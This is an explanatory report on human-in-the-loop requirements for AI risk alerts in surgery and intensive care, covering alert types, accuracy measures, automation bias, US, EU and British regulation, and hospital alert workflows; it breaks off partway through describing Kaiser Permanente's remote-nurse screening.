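# Human-in-the-Loop Requirements for AI Risk Alerts in Surgery and Intensive Care

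## What AI risk alerts are and what it means to keep a human in the loop

An AI risk alert is a message from software that a patient is likely to have or soon develop a dangerous condition. Hospitals use these alerts in operating rooms and intensive care units to warn of low blood pressure, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail) and other changes that staff can treat better if they know early. The alert only advises staff, and under a human-in-the-loop requirement, a clinician must review it before the patient's treatment changes.

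### One alert, from sensor to decision

For example, in a trial at a hospital in Taiwan, Lai, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension*, studied 60 adults having long operations under general anesthesia. A sensor attached to a catheter in each patient's wrist artery sampled the blood pressure 100 times a second. Software used the shape of the pressure wave to compute the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI), a commercial score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of imminent low blood pressure. The trial defined low blood pressure as a mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average over a heartbeat, below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. The monitor updated its values every 20 seconds and gave a visible and audible alarm when the score rose above 85.

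At that moment the patient's pressure could still be normal. The anesthesiologist and nurse had instructions to act within two minutes. To help them find the cause, the monitor also displayed measures such as the variation in how much blood the heart pumps per beat, which can point to a need for fluid, and the resistance of the blood vessels. They could then give fluid, a drug that tightens the vessels, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, or fluid with either drug, or they could observe. In the 30 patients whose teams could see and hear the alarm, the median time from alarm to first treatment was 42.8 seconds.

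Under the protocol's option to observe, a clinician could note the alarm and administer nothing. The software could not administer anything itself.

### Three families of alert

Alerts differ most usefully by what the software reads, because the input largely fixes how far ahead the warning can come.

The hypotension prediction index (HPI) is one of the alerts that analyze continuous waveforms from bedside monitors. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Anaesthesiology* reports that early validation studies found the index could predict low blood pressure 5, 10 and 15 minutes before onset. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) point out in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* that researchers still dispute how reliable those studies were.

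Other alerts use laboratory results, vital signs and clinical notes from the electronic health record to predict problems hours ahead. Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues (2024), in *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care*, name sepsis and general deterioration as the two prominent uses. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) gives reported lead times of 4 to 12 hours before clinicians recognize sepsis.

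*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes one such tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), based on interviews with 20 of its users. When TREWS raises an alert, a clinician opens a page in the record and confirms that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information arrives. The page lists the measurements behind the alert and marks the most influential ones with a star. Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 53% of the alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours, which would be too slow to be useful for a falling blood pressure.

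Clinicians may reject an alert that comes too early for them to check. At the hospital where Henry and colleagues did their interviews, clinicians wanted alerts they could verify at the bedside, so the developers held each one back until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction.

Alerts based on surgical video have the least time to arrive. Most of the research behind the examples here concerns keyhole removal of the gallbladder, where the surgeon can mistake the main bile duct for the small duct that has to be cut. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, cite an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries, which found that a visual illusion was the primary cause of 97%. Software that outlines the anatomy at risk might correct the illusion, but it has to keep up with the live video.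 Systems in their review took between 0.06 and 0.18 seconds per image, and they note that even an accurate alert may do no good if it arrives after a hazardous maneuver has begun.

Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, built an overlay that colors an "alert zone" near the bile duct. They showed ten-second clips to ten surgeons in their fifth or sixth year after graduation and asked whether a proposed incision point was safe. Correct answers rose from 58% without the overlay to 90% with it. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, used recordings, and excluded patients with moderate or severe inflammation, whose anatomy is hardest to read. Surgeons have used similar overlays live, for example in the stomach operations described in *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for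 laparoscopic gastrectomy*. Cosma and colleagues found no study showing that any such system for gallbladder surgery had reduced bile duct injuries.

Many video systems continuously shade part of the picture and never issue a separate message, so whoever specifies such a system has to decide what counts as an alert and what counts as a response to it.

### From display to supervised action

Software can have more or less control over treatment. At the lowest level, it only displays information, such as a score or an outline on a video image. At the second level, it advises by sounding an alarm or showing a recommendation, and the clinician decides what to do and does it. At the third level, it prepares an order, a dose or a device setting and carries it out once a clinician approves. At the highest level considered here, called closed-loop control, it adjusts treatment itself while a clinician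 supervises and can step in.

Closed-loop delivery of anesthetics is the standard example of supervised action. *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia* defines a machine as automated when it can alter its own function without direct input from the user, in pursuit of an objective the user has set. By that definition, the HPI monitor in Taiwan did not automate treatment, however quickly the staff responded to it. An infusion pump that raised a drug dose whenever the HPI score passed 85 would count as automated treatment, even with an anesthesiologist standing beside it.

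Published schemes divide levels of automation differently. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts alerts and annotations on its "assistive" level. Analytical recommendations belong to the "advisory" level above, where a clinician must approve or reject each output and the system makes no changes by itself. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal article on European data protection law, separates assisting systems from partly and fully automated ones. Its partly automated systems make medical decisions themselves, with human input in certain cases. The system's design determines which cases those are, and all other decisions go ahead without review, yet a vendor could fairly say that such a product has a human in the loop.

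A single automation level for a whole product can hide differences between its functions. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting separately what the machine can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend; how far the workflow runs without continuous input; and who approves high-risk actions, overrides the system and remains accountable. In intensive care, *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions* assigns levels task by task, with more automation for analyzing medical data than for diagnosing or prescribing. A specification should also assign levels by task, because one product may display a trend, advise on its cause and prepare an order, and each function needs its own limit.

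### Four conditions for a strict design

The phrase "human in the loop" has no single legal definition, and engineers also use it in other senses. *AI and professional liability assessment in healthcare* describes it as a way to bring human skill into every step of the machine learning process. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* applies it to clinicians who interact with a learning system during both training and use. A hospital could buy a product that had a human in the loop during training and find that nobody reviews its output at the bedside.

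A strict human-in-the-loop design is one in which no order, drug dose or device setting changes until an identified clinician has reviewed the alert and chosen to act. It has four conditions:

1. The software cannot change treatment.
2. A named clinician receives the alert.
3. That clinician has the time and the information to judge it.
4. That clinician can reject it.

An auditor can check the ban on changing treatment by examining whether the design contains any path from the score to a pump, a ventilator or an active order without a human action in between. In a letter to the manufacturer, the US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (2023), placed HPI in a category of predictive heart and circulation devices. FDA's *Product Classification* defines devices in this category as "not intended to independently direct therapy." This definition limits the device's intended use, but it does not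 establish who receives the alarm or whether that person is free to look at it.

Naming a recipient is much harder for an alert in the electronic record than for one in an operating room, where the anesthesiologist is a few feet from the monitor. Several people can open an alert in the record, and each can assume that someone else has handled it. TREWS partly addresses this by giving nurses and prescribing clinicians separate sections of the page and allowing only prescribers to place orders.

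A design that appears to comply can most easily fail by giving the clinician too little time or information. Suppose a box appears with a recommended dose and an "accept" button, and the anesthesiologist, busy with a difficult airway, presses it to clear the screen. The log now records that a human approved the dose, but this does not establish that the anesthesiologist had a chance to disagree. A confirmation click alone therefore cannot meet the condition of sufficient time and information.

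The problem is most serious in surgery. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in Relias Media's *Ethical Problems When Using Artificial Intelligence Assistance During Surgery*, gives the example of software that classifies tissue as benign or malignant during the operation, when the surgeon has little time to evaluate the answer. Adding explanations to the screen helps only if clinicians have time to read them. Henry and colleagues found that competing demands on clinicians' time limited their use of features such as the display of influential measurements. The physicians highly valued looking at the patient, since the software has no access to much of what they see at the bedside. A physician may therefore need a few minutes in the patient's room to get adequate information for evaluating a sepsis alert.

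Clinicians need a practical way to reject an alert as well as the formal right to do so. TREWS has dismiss and pause options, and the Taiwanese protocol allowed observation. For video overlays, Cosma and colleagues want surgeons to be able to hide the display, ask for a clean view and record that they disagree. They also warn against "green-light" wording that could suggest permission to cut. A buyer might reasonably question the overlay that Sonoda and colleagues tested for the same reason, because it marks its alert zone in green. Outside pressure can also weaken the right to reject. Several clinicians told Henry and colleagues that they feared regulators might use such systems to standardize care even where the clinician disagreed.

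### Counting right and wrong alerts

Clinicians can judge an alert better if they know how often alerts of that kind are right. The table gives hypothetical counts for a sepsis alert that screens 1,000 patients.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the software raises an alert, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it raises no alert, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. At this PPV, about seven in ten alerts that the bedside clinician receives are false, even though sensitivity and specificity are fairly high.

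PPV also depends on how common the condition is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis and the software performed as before, it would raise 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, and the PPV would fall to about 7%. A PPV measured in one hospital or unit therefore does not apply to another with a different mix of patients.

Real systems vary widely in performance. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that an independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely deployed commercial tool, found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Henry and colleagues report a sensitivity of 82% for TREWS and say that clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Those clinicians had just seen the alert when they made that judgment, so the two systems' figures are not strictly comparable.

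Overall accuracy, the share of cases that the software gets right, can be badly misleading. Cosma and colleagues describe a detector for the common bile duct with an accuracy of 94%. The duct was visible in 468 of the 499 test clips, and the software found it in 465 of them. But it also reported a duct in 25 of the 31 clips that had none, so its specificity was 19%.

Studies should also state how they count alarms. A monitor that refreshes every 20 seconds can sound several alarms before a single fall in pressure. Lai and colleagues treated all alarms within 15 minutes of the first as one event when they measured response times. Another team could count each alarm separately and report a different PPV from the same recordings.

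### Overrides, unanswered alerts and automation bias

An override is a clinician's explicit decision not to follow an alert, such as dismissing a TREWS alert. An unanswered alert has no recorded response, so the record alone can't show whether the clinician missed it, ignored it, or considered and silently rejected it. About one in nine TREWS alerts never received an evaluation, and these count as unanswered.

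The difference between an override and an unanswered alert matters to an auditor because only an override leaves a judgment to examine. Some writers merge the two, as Mirugwe (2026) does in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* by using "silent override" for clinicians learning to ignore unreliable recommendations. If nobody records the decision, the log shows only an unanswered alert, and a hospital that counts it as an override will credit its staff with a review that may never have happened.

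Clinicians can also make mistakes by relying too much on the software, which is known as automation bias. They make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as when an anesthesiologist gives a drug to prevent a predicted drop in blood pressure that would not have happened. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the software didn't prompt them, such as when a ward team doesn't treat a visibly worsening patient because no sepsis alert has appeared. One physician interviewed by Henry and colleagues worried that many peers would let a tool tell them what to do "and stop assessing."

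A strict human-in-the-loop design offers some protection against errors of commission, because a clinician can stop wrong advice before it reaches the patient. It offers almost none against errors of omission, because when no alert appears, the clinician has nothing to review. This happened with the ten patients with sepsis whom the software missed in the invented table. For surgery, Cosma and colleagues state that when the software shows nothing or is uncertain, the surgeon should fall back on ordinary judgment and never take the lack of a warning as a sign that the field is safe.

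## What regulators and laws require

How closely regulators examine a risk alert depends mostly on what data the software reads and how quickly the clinician has to act. In the United States, FDA normally reviews an alert before sale if it is a medical device. It doesn't review software that isn't a device, such as exempt decision support, so the hospital may be the first outside party to test whether the alert works. European device law has no equivalent exemption, and from 2028 the EU's AI Act will add duties for the hospital.

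### The four US criteria

Congress drew the American line in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which took some clinical decision support (CDS) out of the legal definition of a device. FDA explains how it reads the exemption in guidance of 29 January 2026, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A software function has to meet all four criteria:

1. **Input.** It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system such as electrocardiogram leads.
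2. **Information.** It displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as practice guidelines.
3. **Recommendation.** It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. **Independent review.** It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

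The guidance is not legally binding, so a developer may take another approach that satisfies the statute. FDA applies the criteria to each function separately, so one product can contain both a device function and an exempt one.

Under the input criterion, HPI and surgical overlays are both devices, no matter how well their output is explained on screen. HPI analyzes a continuous pressure waveform, and surgical overlays analyze images taken for a medical purpose.

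Alerts that read the electronic record are harder to classify. FDA treats repeated or sequential measurements as a "pattern," but generally not routine vital signs taken at separate clinical encounters. Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel and suggests options for intravenous fluids can be exempt. Software that uses a series of troponin tests over 24 hours to look for heart damage analyzes a pattern. So does software that reads hourly oxygen saturation and heart rate, even if the readings come from the record. An intensive care alert built on hourly charting will therefore probably not qualify for the exemption.

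It is still unclear how often, between daily and hourly, measurements must be taken to count as a pattern. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) notes that FDA removed a passage calling sampling frequency an important consideration, which may signal a more lenient reading. But in one of FDA's remaining examples, about heartbeat intervals from a portable monitor, sampling frequency is still the reason for failure.

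To meet the information criterion, the software should use the kind of information that clinicians exchange about a patient's care, and accepted sources should support that information's relevance. The law firm Covington notes that FDA does not address tools that rely on novel data or proprietary algorithms, which could include many AI alerts.

The recommendation criterion favors a list of options over a specific diagnosis or directive, and a single risk score does not meet it. But since January 2026, FDA has said it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software with a single output if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. Under this policy, called enforcement discretion, the software is still legally a device. At a town hall for industry in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*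 (2026), an FDA official confirmed that a single risk score can qualify.

### Time pressure and independent review

To make independent review possible, FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. For each patient, the output should also show relevant gaps, such as missing or unexpected data. The most useful information should come first, so that the clinician isn't overloaded.

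FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the criterion even if the developer does all of this, because the clinician "is unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis of the recommendation. A vendor therefore can't avoid device status just by promising that a clinician will review every alert, because the clinician also needs time to do it.

Three of FDA's own examples are close to the alerts used in surgery and intensive care:

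- **Sepsis alarms.** Software that analyzes patient information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis, and then alerts a clinician, is a device. It gives a specific diagnostic output, and its alarm supports a time-critical decision. This holds even if every input is ordinary information from the chart.
- **Deterioration alerts from hourly readings.** Software that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart rate readings fails all four criteria.
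- **Prediction of death during surgery.** Software that predicts death during an operation or hospital stay from near-real-time measurements, in order to guide immediate escalation of care, is a device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, the slides for the March town hall, attribute this to the independent-review criterion.

FDA contrasts the last example with software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. FDA does not intend to regulate the transplant software. Both predict death after a major event, but doctors and patients use the transplant software to plan and have time to question its estimates.

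The line between these cases is unclear. The guidance treats software as time-critical when it predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, and also when it uses daily readings to predict a hospital stay for heart failure. But FDA said at the town hall that not every function that warns of harm within 24 hours fails, and that neither an acute care setting nor an intensive care population is enough on its own to decide the question. Covington notes that the agency has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

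A score for the risk of pressure sores over the coming week might therefore qualify for leniency in an intensive care unit, while a sepsis alarm on the same screen would not. A developer who is unsure can ask FDA for a formal determination. If a vendor tells a hospital that an alert is "not a device", the hospital should ask for the written analysis, including how much time the vendor assumes the clinician will have.

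### What changed in January 2026

Under FDA's 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions failed the recommendation criterion because FDA considered it to do more than support or provide a recommendation. Critics replied that the statute mentions no limit based on time. On 6 January 2026, FDA moved its treatment of time-critical decisions to the independent-review criterion, which provides a firmer basis because clinicians cannot review the grounds for a recommendation without time to read them.

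The 6 January version left time-critical wording under the recommendation criterion, which National Law Review suspected was an oversight. FDA deleted it in the 29 January version. In several examples, FDA still says that software fails "Criterion 3 or 4" because it gives a specific output and supports a time-critical decision, but doesn't specify which of these would be enough on its own.

Time pressure now counts against independent review. For most alerts this doesn't change the result, and Covington describes the overall approach as unchanged. It does affect the new leniency toward single outputs, which covers only software that meets every criterion except the one on recommendations. A time-critical risk score cannot benefit because it also fails the criterion on independent review. An auditor should check which version of the guidance a vendor's analysis used.

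### The objection about the 2004 paper

FDA supports its position on time-critical decisions by saying that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user can't adequately consider other information. Its only citation for this is a 2004 paper by M. L. Cummings, presented at an aerospace conference. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that the paper predates the widespread use of smartphones and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their practice.

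The criticism of the citation is fair. One aerospace paper can't show how much an anesthesiologist's reliance on software grows under pressure, and researchers have since studied automation bias in clinicians directly.

The statute exempts software only if the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. An anesthesiologist with a minute to act can't study a validation summary, so FDA's conclusion doesn't depend on whether haste also makes people more trusting. Failing the criterion mainly makes the software subject to device regulation; it doesn't ban the alert. A more damaging criticism is that FDA sets no threshold for "time-critical", so a developer can measure how long a review takes but can't know whether that is fast enough.

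### What device status demands

FDA placed both HPI and the first AI sepsis test of its type in class II through the De Novo process. This process is for new kinds of device that would otherwise fall automatically into class III, the most tightly regulated class. Class II devices must meet general requirements and "special controls" that FDA writes for each type. Later manufacturers can use the shorter 510(k) route by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

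Edwards Lifesciences asked FDA to classify its Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) in 2016, and FDA did so in March 2018. The published order, *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Adjunctive Predictive Cardiovascular Indicator* (2022), lists two risks that could lead to delayed or incorrect treatment: the software may produce a wrong output, or the user may misinterpret the output or rely on it too much.

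Under the special controls, the manufacturer must validate the algorithm on an independent data set and use clinical data that represent the intended patients. It must also assess the risk that users will misread the output. Two further items are especially useful to a hospital:

- The manufacturer must report sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and negative predictive value (the share of "no alert" results that are correct) as both percentages and numbers. A buyer can use the numbers to work out how many false alerts lie behind a percentage.
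- The label must give a specific time, or a range of times, between the output and the predicted event, accounting for differences in patients and settings. This is the manufacturer's own figure for warning time, and a hospital should have it before deciding who will receive the alert.

FDA (2024) set newer and more extensive controls for sepsis software when it authorized Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. The test uses up to 22 inputs from a patient's record to place the patient in one of four categories of risk for sepsis within 24 hours. It covers only patients whose clinician already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture.

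The manufacturer of such software must report performance for relevant groups of patients and test what happens when inputs are missing. It must also show that the intended users can use the device safely and interpret its results correctly in the setting where they will work. The label must warn against using the output as the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis or is at risk of it. After launch, the manufacturer must follow a plan for monitoring performance in real use, looking for the causes of any change, and telling users how the device is currently performing. The HPI order requires no equivalent plan, so a hospital that buys a waveform alert may want to write one into the contract.

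A recent clearance shows why the details of an authorization matter. On 30 April 2026 FDA (2026) cleared a sepsis flag from Bayesian Health as substantially equivalent to the ImmunoScore. Medical Device Network identifies it as part of the TREWS platform, the early warning system that Henry and colleagues studied. The two products are equivalent in law but work differently:

| | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health flag |
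|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with suspected sepsis and a blood culture order | Any adult in acute care |
| Prediction | Once | Continuous, within an hour of new data |
| Patient inputs | 22 | 115 |
| Output | Risk score and one of four categories | "Sepsis Risk High" flag |
| Intensive care | Not validated | Within the intended use |

The flag has not been validated for patients who had surgery in the past 90 minutes, or for trauma patients whom staff have not yet stabilized. A surgical intensive care unit receives both, so before switching the flag on, its staff would have to decide whether to suppress it for these patients or show it with a warning.

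Neither classification order expressly requires a test of whether clinicians notice and reject the device's wrong outputs, or evidence that the device improves patient outcomes. Both orders place their duties on the manufacturer, which leaves the hospital to decide who receives the alerts, protect that person's time to review them and make it practical to reject them.

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026) reports that the agency plans to finalize its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year and to draft advice on generative AI.

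### The European Union: device law first, then the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that provides information used to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. An independent assessor, called a notified body, therefore has to examine it.

That examination triggers the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs third-party assessment, or a safety component of one. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) records that the industry body wanted its members to face the AI requirements only through device law, but that industrial AI won an exemption and medical devices did not. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* confirms that AI-enabled devices remain high-risk.

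Article 14, on human oversight, is mainly a rule about design. As adopted in 2024, it requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
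- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. It does not require a clinician to approve each change in treatment, as a strict human-in-the-loop design would, so a closed-loop anesthetic pump with an attentive supervisor could comply. A hospital that wants approval before every change has to specify it.

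Article 26 covers the deployer, here the hospital, which must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

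A hospital might assign sepsis alerts to a nurse who can't dismiss them without a physician's permission, or who has twelve other patients to watch. It would then struggle to show that the nurse had the authority or support the article requires for an overseer. The two articles oblige the provider to make overriding possible and the hospital to choose people who are allowed to do it, but they don't give clinicians a personal right to override.

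The Act's duties do not all start to apply on the same date. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and, National Law Review reports, took effect three days later. The Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, but Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended article on timing, shows separate dates for the part that contains Articles 14 and 26. For medical devices, Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives the date as 2 August 2028.

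A hospital that installs an alert in 2027 therefore has to comply with device law but does not yet have to meet Article 26 for that alert. There are two complications:

- The Act separately lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses, and that list applies from 2 December 2027. A sepsis tool that also sorts patients on arrival might face the earlier date.
- The 2024 text largely spared systems already on the market until their design changed significantly. A buyer should check how the amended transitional rules treat the product. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the 2026 additions and deletions in the full text.

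Manufacturers should not need two separate approvals. One integrated assessment covers both laws, according to *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, a statement from Team-NB, the association of notified bodies. However, Team-NB warns that notified bodies might need a new designation under the AI Act and that the amendments extended the transition by only a year. As a result, hospitals could face a shortage of newly certified products around 2028.

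### Britain, hospital accreditation and state law

In Great Britain, alert software with a medical purpose falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and the EU AI Act does not apply. Since June 2025, manufacturers there have had stronger duties to monitor devices in use. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) also has two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organizations that deploy their products. Both require a hazard log and a clinical safety officer, so an English hospital has to do its own risk assessment even when the manufacturer has done one.

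In British data protection law, a decision counts as solely automated under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 if it had no meaningful human involvement. A clinician who presses "accept" to clear the screen might not count as meaningfully involved. The rules for newer products may also change, since American and British officials have discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

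In the United States, accreditation affects hospitals more directly than FDA's device orders do. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends a governance structure, local quality monitoring, checks for risk and bias, staff training and confidential reporting of safety events. The guidance is voluntary and is not an accreditation requirement.

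State laws on AI in medicine can require human review without protecting the reviewer. Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records the AI creates. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, reserves decisions about medical necessity for licensed professionals, but it governs health insurers and does not cover bedside alerts. Neither law stops a hospital from disciplining a nurse who overrides a sepsis alert.

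An auditor checking for a statutory right to override alerts should look for wording that restrains the employer, and should confirm that the text is enacted law, because a bill that hasn't been enacted protects nobody. Where no statute applies, the hospital can state in its own policy that clinicians may reject any alert on clinical grounds without penalty. Such a policy can't settle malpractice liability.

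### Requirements side by side

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | The alert | The clinician | The hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: alert that is a device | In force | Validation, usability assessment and labeling; expected warning time for HPI; monitoring after launch for sepsis software | No direct duty; labels warn against relying on the output alone | No direct duty under the classification orders |
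| US: exempt CDS | In force | Must meet all four criteria, which rules out time-critical uses | Must be able to review the basis for the advice | No FDA review to rely on, so local testing matters more |
| EU: Medical Device Regulation | In force | Notified body assessment | Not the focus of the rules | Not the focus of the rules |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Must allow people to understand, disregard and stop it | Needs competence, training, authority and support to oversee it | Assign oversight, follow instructions, monitor, report risks and keep logs |
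| Great Britain | In force; DCB standards cover England | Device rules and monitoring after launch; DCB0129 safety work | Meaningful involvement, if the decision is not to count as solely automated | DCB0160 risk assessment, hazard log and safety officer |
| US: Joint Commission guidance | Voluntary | Checks for risk and bias | Training | Governance, monitoring and reporting of safety events |
| Texas SB 1188 | In force | No design rules for alerts | Review records that AI creates | No express duty to protect overrides |

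## Deciding who receives the alert and what happens next

Device law leaves hospitals to decide who answers a risk alert. Hospitals have tried at least four arrangements on a large scale. One relies on a rapid response team of critical care staff, who go to patients getting worse outside the intensive care unit.

| Arrangement | Example | First to see the alert | Decides on treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
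| Bedside confirmation | TREWS, five Johns Hopkins hospitals | Staff caring for the patient | The patient's prescriber |
| Remote nurse screening | Advance Alert Monitor, Kaiser Permanente | A nurse in another building | The patient's physician |
| Remote anesthesia team | Anesthesiology Control Tower, St. Louis | A team outside the operating room | The anesthesia clinician in the room |
| Automatic summons | RWJBarnabas Health, 11 hospitals | The rapid response team | Clinicians at the bedside |

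None of the main studies compared one recipient with another, and only the anesthesia study assigned patients at random. Most of the other evidence comes from wards and emergency departments, so an intensive care unit can copy the workflows but shouldn't expect the same results.

### The bedside clinician confirms the alert

With TREWS, the sepsis system described earlier, the clinicians caring for the patient answer the alert. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. After adjustment for how sick the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

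Mirugwe calls this work a trial, but nobody assigned patients to prompt or late confirmation. Clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, and their choices depended on things that also affect survival. At the same hospitals, they were more likely to dismiss an alert on a patient with sepsis who lacked typical symptoms or was very ill in general. Very ill patients die more often, so the confirmed group could do better even if confirming changed nothing. Researchers can adjust for the severity recorded in the chart, but not fully for what a physician saw at the bedside or how well the team on duty worked.

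The figures on antibiotics have a similar problem. Among patients with sepsis, the median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But the comparison group included patients whose alerts clinicians had dismissed, and a clinician who has decided that a patient doesn't have sepsis is unlikely to order antibiotics. When the researchers instead counted every alert that a physician evaluated within three hours, whether confirmed or dismissed, the difference was 1.12 hours.

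Emergency clinicians, and clinicians who had recently handled a TREWS alert, were each about 22% more likely to evaluate a new one within three hours. Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert after a day with many alerts, and they dismissed more alerts in the evening and at night.

Clinicians can respond to an alert promptly and still be wrong. In the TREWS study, they dismissed 712 (29%) of the 2,463 promptly evaluated alerts on patients who had sepsis and went on to receive a substantial course of antibiotics. Some of those dismissals may have been reasonable at the time, because TREWS can flag a patient before the typical signs appear. A dismissal should therefore expire, so that the alert can return if the patient gets worse.

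Clinicians eventually evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts, an unusually high share. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023, according to Mirugwe. That model reportedly identified 87% of high-risk cases overall, but only 53% when it used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A clinician who has ordered the culture already suspects sepsis and learns little from the alert.

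Randomized trials give better evidence that alerts to bedside staff can help, although some tested simple rules instead of AI. In the SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia, 45 wards with about 60,000 patients switched on a sepsis alert at different, randomly chosen times. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the alert went to the patient's nurse and physician, and the hospitals expected them to acknowledge it and document their response. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality over 90 days was about 15% lower in relative terms with the alert on.

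*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* describes a smaller trial of paged alerts about unfinished sepsis treatment. Clinicians placed all the recommended orders for 29.6% of patients in the paging group and 21.1% in the control group. Mortality was nearly the same, at 8.4% and 8.3%, but the trial had only 1,377 patients and could have missed a modest benefit.

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts had measured their effects in real use. In one of the three, a randomized trial in a Thai emergency department, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with about 60% without it.

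The largest effect on mortality in a randomized trial came from CONCERN, software that searches nursing records for signs that nurses are worried about a patient. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the alert and 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death per 250 patients. According to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah, the alert went to the whole care team, and the software ran in the control units without alerting staff.

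Showing an alert to the whole team fits poorly with a strict human-in-the-loop design, which requires a named clinician to receive it. A hospital can show the alert to everyone and still make one person responsible for responding.

### A remote nurse screens the alert

At Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California, the staff at the bedside don't see the alerts at all. Escobar (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describes how the Advance Alert Monitor works:

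1. Every hour, the software estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours.
2. If the risk reaches 8%, a specially trained nurse at a remote site reviews the patient's chart.
3. The remote nurse contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the patient's physician.
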